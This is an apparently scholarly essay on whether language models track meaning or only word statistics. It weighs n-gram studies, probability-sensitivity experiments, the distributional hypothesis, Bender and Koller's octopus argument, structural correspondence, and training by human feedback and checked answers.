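In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how closely such rules match a transformer's predictions. He trained a model with 160 million parameters on simple children's stories. His rules used up to the last seven tokens and could keep a token, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. For example, the model's top prediction after "Roxy loved to" was "play", although the story continued with "climb". A rule that matched any word followed by "loved to" also predicted "play".

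For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether both ranked the same token first. He also tested a single "back-off" rule, which always uses the longest recent string, up to a set limit, that occurs in the training text. The agreement with the model was as follows:

| Most recent tokens used | Single back-off rule | Best rule for each prediction |
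|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 48.7% | 54.3% |
| 5 | 54.6% | 68.8% |
| 7 | 56.7% | 78.0% |

A slightly different measure of closeness raised the best figure to 79 per cent. The figure for a larger model trained on Wikipedia was 68 per cent.

The figures of 78 and 79 per cent support the narrow reading less strongly than they appear to, because Nguyen had 378 rules to choose from and, for each prediction, chose the closest match after seeing what the model predicted. He calls the results a description of the model, not an explanation, because an explanation would specify in advance which rule applies. The back-off rule does specify this, and its predictions differed from the model's in 43 per cent of cases. Using more tokens would probably not have raised agreement much, since going from six tokens to seven added less than one percentage point.

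Some of Nguyen's other findings are more favourable to Titus. He trained the same model five times, with the stories in a different order each time. Where the five versions made similar predictions, a simple n-gram rule tended to fit those predictions well, so the model's most consistent predictions are also the easiest to describe by word counts. But as training went on, the model's predictions moved away from rules that use few tokens and closer to rules that use more, so the simplest statistics seem to describe an earlier stage of training better than they describe the finished model.

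On the narrow reading, the Statistical Hypothesis is testable and probably false. Even in children's stories, no single rule that Nguyen tested came close to matching a small model. He thinks the best models go well beyond n-gram rules, and that writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request requires a high-level conceptual understanding of language. He speculates that such models might instead use statistics about categories of words.

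That suggestion leads towards a much wider reading, on which any regularity in text counts as a statistic. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the preceding text, so on this reading everything it does is statistical by definition. Suppose researchers found an internal state that stood for Texas and showed that the model used it to name the capital. A defender of the wide reading could reply that texts about Texas have distinctive regularities and that the internal state merely tracks one of them. No experiment could count against this reply, and it would also apply to a person answering by text message, since her replies are regularly related to the messages she receives.

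Titus's best reply lies between these two readings. She could allow any statistic, however complicated, provided that someone states it without mentioning meaning and uses it to make predictions in advance. For the Dallas example, the statistic might be which city's name most often follows "capital" in passages that contain "Dallas". If the input also said that Texas had just moved its capital to Waco, a system that used only this statistic would still answer "Austin", while one that followed the meaning should answer "Waco".

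If the model answered "Waco", Titus could propose a richer statistic, such as a tendency to repeat a name that recently appeared near "capital". But she would have to test it on new passages, for instance one saying that Texas had considered and rejected Waco. Choosing a new statistic after every answer would have the same problem as choosing the best of Nguyen's 378 rules.

This reply makes the Statistical Hypothesis a serious scientific claim, but it also requires more of Titus. She says that anyone who attributes semantic states to a model must show that those states explain the model's behavior better than word co-occurrence does. That comparison requires a detailed explanation based on co-occurrence, which she doesn't provide for any transformer.

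### Errors that depend on probability

The Statistical Hypothesis predicts that how common a piece of text is will affect a model's answers, even in tasks where it should make no difference. McCoy and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using eleven tasks.

One task was to decode a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. Each message has only one correct answer, regardless of how likely anyone is to write it. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable string of words, and only 13 per cent when it was improbable. When reversing a list of words, it was correct 97 per cent of the time for probable answers and 53 per cent for improbable ones.

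The familiarity of the task mattered too. Ciphers that shift letters by 13 places are over 100 times more common on the internet than ciphers that shift them by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not having been planned from the beginning when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it produced a sentence about not being ready for the apocalypse. It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when McCoy and colleagues asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

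These errors are good evidence that text probability affects how GPT-4 works, but weaker evidence that nothing else does. A person deciphering bad handwriting is also more likely to read an unusual phrase as a common one, but still understands the text. In some of the tasks, the improbable answers were jumbled words that made no sense, so a system sensitive to meaning might also have favoured the probable ones. The comparisons between 13 and 12 places and between the two formulas avoid this problem, but they concern letters and numbers, so they provide little evidence about whether GPT-4 is sensitive to what ordinary sentences mean.

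A year later, the same researchers tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model further trained to solve problems step by step. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that it did much better on rare tasks than earlier models but was still sensitive to probability. Its accuracy at decoding messages ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It sorted words about equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when every word in a list began with "i", it did substantially better at alphabetical order, the more common task.

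*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) still illustrates the effect with the older figures for GPT-4. None of these results measures how strongly probability affects models released in 2025 and 2026. The original tasks may be so easy for those models that accuracy no longer reveals any difference. But the effect can remain even when accuracy is nearly perfect. o1-preview formed acronyms correctly 100 per cent of the time from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent of the time from the second letters, yet it used far more tokens on the second-letter acronyms, which are rarer.

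## Whether sensitivity to word statistics is already sensitivity to meaning

Titus's comparison assumes that tracking where words occur is different from tracking what they mean. But if a word's meaning is just its place in the pattern of use, the two explanations being compared are the same. Someone who holds that view could accept that language models respond only to word statistics and still conclude that the models respond to meaning.

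### Two readings of the distributional hypothesis

Word2Vec and similar systems are based on the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings (Schüle, *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, 2024). The hypothesis goes back to the linguists Zellig Harris (1954) and J. R. Firth (1957).

The claim that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts describes a correlation, and it allows exceptions. "Hot" and "cold" fit into many of the same sentences although they are opposites. A researcher can use a word's contexts as a proxy for its meaning, much as a sailor uses a falling barometer as a sign of a storm. But a device that shuts a hatch whenever the barometer falls is responding to air pressure rather than to storms, and a model that responds to a word's contexts may likewise not be responding to its meaning.

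On a stronger reading, having a meaning is the same thing as having a certain overall pattern of use in text. Position and meaning would then be identical, as H2O and water are. If contact with H2O explains why a nail rusted, so does contact with water. Similarly, a word's meaning would explain whatever its position explained, so a model whose behaviour depended on positions would automatically meet the functioning criterion. The correlation between position and meaning does not by itself support this conclusion.

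The strong reading also implies that even a program storing only how often each token follows every other token is sensitive to a small part of meaning, because it is sensitive to a small part of the pattern. A defender can accept this, but it makes the claim that language models are sensitive to meaning much less interesting.

Titus suspects that people who appeal to the strong reading often have a milder idea in mind. The idea is that meaning depends partly on word statistics, and that a system that represents the statistics thereby represents the meaning. The first claim could be true without the second. The price of a house depends partly on its floor area, but a program that sorts houses by floor area is not sorting them by price.

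Wittgenstein's remarks on meaning and use do not support the strong reading either. Titus points out that Wittgenstein was interested in the social activities in which people use words. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) likewise distinguishes using language to communicate with real people from the distribution of words in a body of text.

### Relations to things

Titus argues that for a representation to mean *dog*, it plausibly has to stand in some relation to dogs, and that facts about which words occur together don't guarantee such a relation. Patterns among words can also differ from patterns among things. Nearly all dogs have four legs, but people rarely write "four-legged dog" because they seldom need to. An externalist may reply that the text is already related to dogs, since people who had met dogs wrote it. Even if this is right, it doesn't support the strong reading,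 because the relation would come from the text's history, and strings with the same statistics could have had a different history.

Titus also objects to how Bhatia supported his account of the Linda problem, in which word vectors reproduced a human error. Bhatia cited psychologists who attributed the error to judgements of typicality. But judging Linda a typical feminist means attributing a property to her because of her other properties, which requires some sensitivity to what would make a person a feminist. Similarly, noticing that tables and chairs go together requires sensitivity to furniture, whereas sensitivity to words is enough to notice that "table" and "chair" do.

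The distinction counts against Bhatia's averaged vectors, which don't attribute properties to anyone, but it doesn't show that learning only from text prevents a system from doing so. The participants in the original experiment also knew Linda only from a written description, and a historian can judge what was typical of a Roman senator without having met one.

### Whether the strong reading makes human understanding an illusion

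Titus argues that defenders of the strong reading are committed, perhaps by accident, to an error theory of our own understanding, a theory that our ordinary judgements about it are mistaken. We take ourselves to respond to dogs and tables, but if only word statistics drove our behaviour, we would be responding to those statistics instead. She adds that the claim was exciting because it said machines interact meaningfully as people do, and that lowering the standard for understanding makes it easier to defend but less exciting.

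This objection works against anyone who thinks people respond only to word statistics. But on the strong reading, tracking the pattern is enough for tracking meaning, and people could track other things too.

The objection is also weaker against someone who accepts inferential semantics, the meaning a word has through its relations to other words, but not referential semantics, its relation to things in the world. On this view, Ann understands "whale" if she can conclude from "Moby is a whale" that Moby is a mammal and not a fish. She does draw these conclusions, so her understanding is real. The view also accepts that she can point out a whale, and denies only that this ability is part of knowing what the word means. Many people would reject this account of what counts as understanding, but it doesn't imply that nobody understands.

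*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that inferentialism requires some interaction with the world to ground meanings. Seeing a cat must be able to lead to saying "this is a cat", and words must be able to lead to action. An inferentialist who accepts this can give a full account of human understanding, but cannot say that a system limited to text has all of it.

Inferential semantics still distinguishes meaning from word statistics. "Dog" may well occur near "cat" more often than near "mammal", but being a dog implies being a mammal and rules out being a cat. Someone who falls back on inferential semantics avoids the error theory by giving up the strong reading. They still have to show that a model follows these implications and not just the word patterns that accompany them.

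### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend language models with a theory of this kind. They hold that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its role, or how it relates to other concepts. They first raise problems for the idea that reference determines meaning. "Justice" has no object to point to, and people can think about an accordion the size of an aphid although none exists. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once thought they were two different things.

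Even "postage stamp" seems not to get its meaning from the objects it refers to. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them larger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Roughly, these are all things that someone pays for and attaches to something so that it will be delivered, so the concept depends on those of payment, letter and delivery. When payment came to include credit cards, people knew straight away that they could use them to buy stamps.

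Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. "Water" meant something before anyone knew that water was H2O, and the discovery enriched its meaning. Similarly, they think a model that learns only from text can have some of a word's meaning, and would gain more from images or other sensory input.

Like Millière and Buckner, they think that a model's training objective does not settle what is inside it. They also think text contains clues to how concepts relate, because human concepts helped produce it. Similarly, astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces those movements.

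This theory fits Titus's criterion well. If a state has its content because of how it interacts with other states, that content can hardly be irrelevant to what the system does. For example, a symbol means "and" only if it combines with other symbols to give "true" when both inputs are true and "false" otherwise. A state that did this reliably would guide the system in a way consistent with its meaning.

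It is difficult to show that a language model has such states. Piantadosi and Hill say that once a model assigns high probability to the claim that people affix stamps to letters so that the letters can be delivered, it has acquired important pieces of the concept's role. But the Statistical Hypothesis also predicts that a model will assign high probability to the word "letters" after "stamps are affixed to". To tell the two apart, we would have to know whether changing the model's state for payment also changed its conclusions about stamps. Piantadosi and Hill rely mostly on behavioural evidence, namely success at tasks that require knowing how concepts relate.

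*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also describes Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should settle the question by studying models' representations and not rely on thought experiments alone.

### Søgaard's positions, and where Titus belongs

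Søgaard sorts the debate by which kinds of meaning each side attributes to models, and on what grounds. He finds five positions in the literature:

1. Models have no semantics at all. He attributes this view to Searle and to Bender and Koller.
2. Models have inferential semantics only. Piantadosi and Hill hold this view, as do Baggio and Murphy.
3. Models also have referential semantics, because the structure of their internal states matches the structure of the world.
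4. Models also have referential semantics, but because their words belong to a chain of human use, as Mandelkern and Linzen argue.
5. Models have inferential semantics, but only chatbots can acquire referential semantics, through human feedback.

Søgaard defends a sixth position, that both internal structure and chains of use can give words their reference. He thinks structure is the more natural explanation for colour words and chains of use for proper names.

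He has a good reason not to rely on chains of use alone. Suppose two models learn from the same text, in which "Benny slams the door" is the only example of slamming a door. Both predict "door" after "Benny slams the", but one has linked "door" to "slams" and the other has linked it to "Benny". The first seems to understand more, even though their words have the same history of use.

Søgaard mentions Titus among the people who deny that models have any semantics, but suggests that they really mean the second position. His reason is the doubtful claim that models would otherwise have had to memorise all their inferences.

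Titus's remarks about dogs, and about tables and chairs, support this reading because they are complaints about missing reference. But she applies her comparison between content and word co-occurrence to inference too. She therefore treats as open whether models make inferences because of what the words mean, though she thinks the evidence so far favours co-occurrence.

Søgaard and Titus also use different standards. For Søgaard, a system has inferential semantics if it has a "world model", by which he means a graph of concepts that covers much of everyday life and has relations we can interpret. He allows that even a database of relations among word meanings, such as WordNet, can count. Titus could agree that language models contain such a graph, but having one does not meet her criterion, because a database does nothing with its contents until someone queries it. Søgaard's interpretation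 of Titus is charitable, but it leaves out her view of what drives the system.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller try to show that no amount of text could be enough. By "form" they mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

that is, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that someone can use it to convey. To understand *e* is to recover *i*. The argument is then:

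1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn that relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates its argument with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable and becomes good at predicting B's replies, but never sees anything the two are talking about. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk, and when A describes a coconut catapult, it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in response to similar messages. But when a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help.

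Piantadosi and Hill object that the first premise assumes, without demonstrating, that meaning needs reference. This is only partly fair, because Bender and Koller allow intents about abstract or purely hypothetical worlds, so a word like "justice" is not a simple counterexample. But Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering what a speaker intends, and a system could perhaps fail at that and still meet Titus's criterion when reasoning about whales.

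The second premise is true by definition, because Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems trained purely to predict strings. But the text can contain more information about meaning than they first suggest. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub and then asking it to run a program, which they think it would have no way of knowing how to do. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes tests that pair inputs with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could work out some of Java's meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They give no argument that a learner could not pick up this ability from other text.

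The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which the story supports less well than it seems to. The octopus has heard only two people's conversations, whereas a modern model's training text includes a lot about bears and sticks. When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" A chatbot today would probably give some usable advice. Bender and Koller would answer that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system can generalise to new messages without memorising replies, whether or not it understands them.

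The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment clearly cannot pick out a coconut. They make the same point with a model trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. They think it could not answer how many dogs in a picture are jumping. That depends on whether the relations among words resemble the relations among things closely enough for a system to match them up.

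### Structural correspondence

A structural correspondence pairs the members of two sets so that a pattern of relations in one set matches a pattern in the other. On an accurate map, for example, the distances between dots are proportional to the distances between the towns they represent. The relations in the two sets can be of different kinds. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of rat brain cells that respond to particular places. Cells for neighbouring places excite one another strongly, so the strength of the connections between cells reflects how close the places are.

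Something similar seems to hold in language models. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues took three models trained only on text and compared their activations for colour words with standard coordinates for how colours look. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant.

A match of this kind is not enough for representation, because matches are too easy to find. Suppose the activation patterns for three words lie in a line, with the second halfway between the others. They match three evenly spaced stations on a straight railway, but also three sisters aged 10, 20 and 30. If any match made something a representation, these patterns would represent the stations, the sisters and countless other things. The mathematician Max Newman raised a version of this problem in 1928. Søgaard replies that a match in language models is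 not trivial, because the measure of distance between vectors is fixed in advance and we can interpret the relations. This makes coincidence less likely, but Williams describes how the activations may match the statistics of colour words, which in turn match the colours. The model might then use only the match with the statistics.

### Aligning one space with another

Søgaard bases his case that models learn reference on evidence that structures match closely enough for a program to align them. In some studies, a program receives word vectors from English text and from German text, with no translations. It searches for a rotation that makes the overall shape of one set fit the other, then pairs each English word with the nearest German one. This produces a rough bilingual dictionary. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models learned only inferential semantics, so they must have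 learned more.

The first step of this argument is doubtful. If "dog" is related to "animal", "bark" and "cat" much as "Hund" is related to "Tier", "bellen" and "Katze", those relations may be enough to align the words. The dictionary would then be evidence that the two languages have similar inferential structures, or only that they have similar word statistics. Bender and Koller discuss a related problem, translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages. They concede that such systems would seem to contradict their conclusion if they became as accurate as systems trained on translated pairs. The alternative they offer is that accurate translation does not require understanding.

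Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, aligned vectors that stand for whole passages of text. They gave their program a million vectors from each of two models, with each model's vectors made from different passages. The program learned to translate vectors between the models. Among other constraints, a translated vector had to look like one the second model could have produced, translating it back had to give roughly the original, and the translation had to preserve the relations among passages.

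To test it, they translated a passage's vector and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors from the second model belonged to the same passage. They tested 20 translations among five models. Six were between models with the same basic design, whose vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. In the other 14, the nearest vector was correct 82 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.01 per cent by chance. The average cosine between the translated vector and the correct one ranged from 0.74 to 0.87.

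These results depended on the training run and the test data. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. They had trained the program on questions and passages from Wikipedia, and when they tested it on medical records, one pair of models matched only 1 per cent of the time.

Even so, coincidence cannot explain matches this good. But the models on both sides learned from text, so the structure they share could be that of the world or that of what people write about it. Søgaard also cites matches with image models and brain recordings, which are better evidence because their source is not text. He calls this relation "weak" referential semantics because it connects words to another representation of the world, not to the world itself. In all these cases, however, a researcher's program finds and uses the match, which shows that the vectors carry information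 but leaves open whether the language model uses it.

### When a correspondence could count

Williams argues that a structural correspondence can give a text-only model's states content about the world if the model exploits it. This requires two things. First, the model's processing has to be sensitive to the relations among its internal states. Nerve cells may differ slightly in colour, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences, so they represent nothing even if they happen to mirror something. Second, the model's success at its task has to depend on how well those relations match the relations among the things represented. Distances in a frog's brain activity might by chance mirror distances among asteroids, but this would not help the frog catch flies, so the activity would not represent asteroids.

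There is some evidence that a language model can use the same internal operation to relate different countries to their capitals. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that a model answered a question about Poland's capital by adding a vector to its activations, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was processing other countries often moved its answer towards their capitals, though in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

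Whether a model's success depends on the match is harder to establish because, as with Shea's theory, the answer varies with the model's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams holds that the task depends on what training rewarded. Next-token prediction rewards probable text, so a model with no other training succeeds when it produces probable text, whether or not that text is true.

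Such a model could still represent the world as a means to that end. If it had to continue a text by someone who was bad at geography, it might start from the actual capitals and then work out which mistakes the writer would make. Or it might go directly from one word to another. To find out which it does, Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the cities that writers mention most often with each country. These sometimes differ, since Sydney, for instance, probably appears with Australia more often than Canberra does. If the model uses the real geography, a closer match with the capitals should improve its predictions more than a closer match with the most-mentioned cities.

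Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) took a step in this direction by changing two models' activations for city names so that they fitted the cities' true coordinates less well. The models became worse at naming the cities' countries. As Williams points out, the researchers did not compare this with the effect of making the activations fit word statistics less well. They also scored the answers for truth, although these models had been trained by next-token prediction, which rewards only probable text.

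## Whether human feedback, checked answers and images change the case

Titus's argument for the Statistical Hypothesis starts from the premise that models are trained to predict text. That describes GPT-3 well, but it is only part of how current models are trained. Companies also train models on human judgements of their answers and on problems whose answers a program can check, and some models also learn from images. If these methods tie training to truth or to the world, the explanation based on word statistics loses some of its support.

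### InstructGPT and uninformative answers

OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT in a similar way to InstructGPT, an earlier model based on GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own answers. According to Titus, the contractors were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. She thought this might make a model sensitive to meaning, because a system plausibly has to respond to what questions and answers mean in order to give answers because they are true.

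InstructGPT did about twice as well as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" But Titus attributes nearly all of this gain to uninformative answers, such as "I have no comment", which the model gave where it would otherwise have been wrong. She concludes that human feedback may do something quite limited, such as blocking outputs that the input does not strongly predict.

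The detailed results do not support her reading. In the standard version of the test, the largest models scored as follows:

| Model | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| GPT-3 trained on example answers only | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% |

Almost all of InstructGPT's true answers were also informative. Titus's description fits only the intermediate model, which was trained on the contractors' examples but not on their rankings. The reply "I have no comment" comes from a different version of the test, in which the standard prompt had an added instruction to give this reply unless completely certain. In that version, true answers rose from 43.8 per cent for GPT-3 to 61.0 per cent for InstructGPT, while answers that were both true and informative rose from 24.2 to 31.5 per cent. Uninformative answers made up more than half,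 but not nearly all, of the gain in true answers.

Other models, trained to judge the answers, produced these scores. Human judges found an improvement that Ouyang and colleagues call "small but significant", so its size is uncertain. InstructGPT still scored well below the human score of 95 per cent reported in *TruthfulQA* (2021).

Without the uninformative answers, Titus loses her evidence that feedback did so little. But a higher score does not show that InstructGPT became sensitive to meaning. It might have learned to answer medical questions in the style of a reference book rather than an internet forum. Reference books contain fewer misconceptions, so the new style would make more of its answers true.

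### What human feedback rewards

Titus also cites OpenAI's 2022 statement that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but false answers, and that this was hard to fix partly because reinforcement learning had "currently no source of truth". The reward came from a model that predicted human preferences, so a false answer could score well if people were likely to prefer it.

The remark concerns the reward, not the mechanism the model acquired, and it does not imply that the reward depends only on word statistics. The contractors read the answers, so the meaning of the answers affected their rankings, but the reward model captured their judgements imperfectly. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors whose rankings they were trained on 72 per cent of the time, and those of other contractors 70 per cent.

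Some of InstructGPT's mistakes look like the result of learning a style. When Ouyang and colleagues asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer gave several theories, some attributed to experts. They suspect that the excessive hedging arose partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

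Other examples suggest that feedback taught the model more than a set of English phrases. Given an instruction in French to write a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote more instructions for stories, whereas InstructGPT wrote the story, even though very little of its feedback data was in French. The researchers chose this prompt as an illustration, though, and did not measure how often feedback carried over to other languages.

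### Rewards for correct answers

A newer method checks whether an answer is correct instead of predicting whether people would prefer it. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant way to further train reasoning models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 among the systems in which it was central.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the method in detail. The company began with a model trained to predict text and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, and ran code against a set of tests. The training procedure then scored each attempt relative to the others:

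*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards),

where *r* is the attempt's reward. Leaving aside a separate reward for layout, suppose *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and only one attempt is correct. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.242, so the correct attempt scores about 3.87 and each of the others about −0.26. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempt more probable and those of the others less so.

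DeepSeek first used this method alone, without human examples of reasoning, to train a model called R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers also grew longer, and at one point it suddenly began to use "wait" much more when rechecking its work. This apparent self-correction is still meaning-semblant behaviour, since a system could learn, without representing what was wrong with its first attempt, that writing "wait" and trying again tends to lead to a correct answer.

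When a program checks the answers, the reward no longer depends on how people usually continue a text. The program would reward the right answer to the altered Celsius formula that GPT-4 got wrong, even if people had rarely written that answer. Titus's description of language models as systems optimised to predict text is therefore incomplete for models like R1.

On Dretske's account, the test is whether training strengthened a pattern in the model because the pattern tracked a quantity in the problem. This is more plausible when the reward depends on getting the quantity right, even though the program that checks the answer understands nothing.

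However, the reward applies only to the final answer, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right number gets the same reward as sound reasoning. The method also needs questions with answers that a program can check, which *SARL* (2026) calls a bottleneck in fields where the right answer is ambiguous. Such training could make a model sensitive to quantities while its use of words such as "dog" or "justice" still depended on word patterns. For general requests, DeepSeek went back to learned reward models when it made the finished R1. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked teaching the model to exploit their flaws.

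### New abilities or better use of old ones

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all receive the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. This suggests that the method may only make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after such training. They used a measure called pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of solving the problem is

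1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

The trained models did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts.

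For example, suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time but never solves the second. Its average accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 2 to 45 per cent, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts has fallen from about 92 to 50 per cent.

The original models' success seems to come from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K school maths problems that each model solved. The original model reached at least one correct answer by valid reasoning on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so on 23 of 25. The researchers conclude that the training methods of the time mostly selected reasoning already available in the original model, though they think that training on a larger scale,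 or through repeated interaction with an environment, might do more.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied whether training can combine old skills into new ones in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They used the Countdown task, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 20 from 3, 5 and 7 as (7 − 3) × 5. After training, models handled longer lists of numbers and solutions whose structure they had not met in training. The researchers argue that pass@*k* does not capture this progress because it counts solved problems without showing how a model combined the steps.

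The evidence on combining skills is mixed:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. Accuracy on those skills often exceeded 69 per cent, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems, where the second needed the answer to the first, and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters got 69.4 per cent right, compared with 40.3 per cent after training on single problems.
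- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that training extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had already seen examples with two parts. Without them, it did not improve at all, even though it could solve each part separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), in which a model did learn to combine skills it already had.

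*Composition-RL* reports higher average accuracy, which does not show that the original model could never have solved the longer chains. Together, the results suggest that training on checked answers can extend a model's existing way of combining steps, but they do not show whether it can create one in a model that has none.

If this training only selects among abilities a model already has, whether the model is sensitive to meaning depends on what it learned from predicting text. But the functioning criterion requires that content *typically* drives what the model does, and selection could affect that. Suppose a mechanism that works according to the meaning of a problem determines the model's answer only once in fifty attempts. If training made this mechanism determine most answers, the model could come to meet the criterion for that task without gaining a new ability.

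If the training does create new abilities, they are harder to explain by statistics from human text. But they might still rest on formal procedures for manipulating symbols, so we would also need evidence that the model's internal states stand for what the problem is about.

### Whether feedback can give a state its content

On some theories, a state's content depends on its function, and its function depends on its history. A heart's function is to pump blood, for instance, because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) argue on this basis that human feedback can give a language model's internal states the function of tracking the world. If people reward true answers, a state may survive training because it tracks the facts that make those answers true.

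Patrick Butlin (2021) argues for a similar conclusion about chatbots, but emphasises how they share concepts with people. According to Søgaard, Butlin requires a chatbot to defer to experts about what a concept applies to, treat different uses of a word as about the same thing, and have states that vary with that thing. Søgaard replies that ordinary language models also seem to meet these conditions, if the people who wrote their training text count as experts.

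Søgaard's main objection to the theory that only chatbots' words refer to things is that it must treat identical models differently. Suppose a language model, A, is already so good at conversation that training it on human feedback leaves all its parameters unchanged. The resulting chatbot, B, is an exact copy of A, but on this theory only B's words refer to things. If people share copies of both online, the theory implies that only some of the copies understand language, although no test of the models themselves could tell them apart.

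If a model answered every training question correctly on every attempt, DeepSeek's method would not correct it, because all its rewards would be equal.

A defender could reply that B's history makes no difference because the feedback changed nothing. Søgaard anticipates this and answers that a tiny change, perhaps in the hundredth decimal place of one parameter, would then separate a model that understands from one that doesn't. The defender could avoid this conclusion by saying that function comes in degrees and that a change too small to affect the answers adds hardly anything.

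Another reply is that A may have the relevant function too. Søgaard notes in passing that developers train language models to predict tokens but also select them for their capabilities. If a company kept A and discarded competing models because A answered questions correctly, this selection could give A's states the function of tracking facts. This reply makes the difference between A and B less puzzling, but anyone who accepts it must give up the claim that only chatbots can have such states.

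Many philosophers accept that otherwise identical things can differ in some respects because of their histories. For example, a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. But a difference only in their histories cannot change how A and B respond from now on. For Titus's criterion, history matters mainly because it may help to determine which contents explain a model's success. Even before anyone looks inside a model, there is more reason to think it has states about numbers if it was rewarded for correct sums than if it was rewarded only for probable text.

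### Images and captions

Titus argues that connecting words with images does not help image generators meet the criterion. She thinks DALL-E produces a picture for "a group of animals standing in the snow" by relying on which images tend to accompany which captions. Captions usually describe what their pictures show, so these patterns are enough to produce a suitable picture.

As evidence, she cites a test by Gary Marcus and colleagues (2022), who asked DALL-E 2 for a red ball on top of a blue pyramid, with the pyramid behind a car that is above a toaster. The prompt tests compositionality, the way the meaning of a phrase depends on its parts and their arrangement. None of the system's ten images was correct. Hardly anyone has captioned such a picture, so a system that had learned only which captions go with which images could easily fail.

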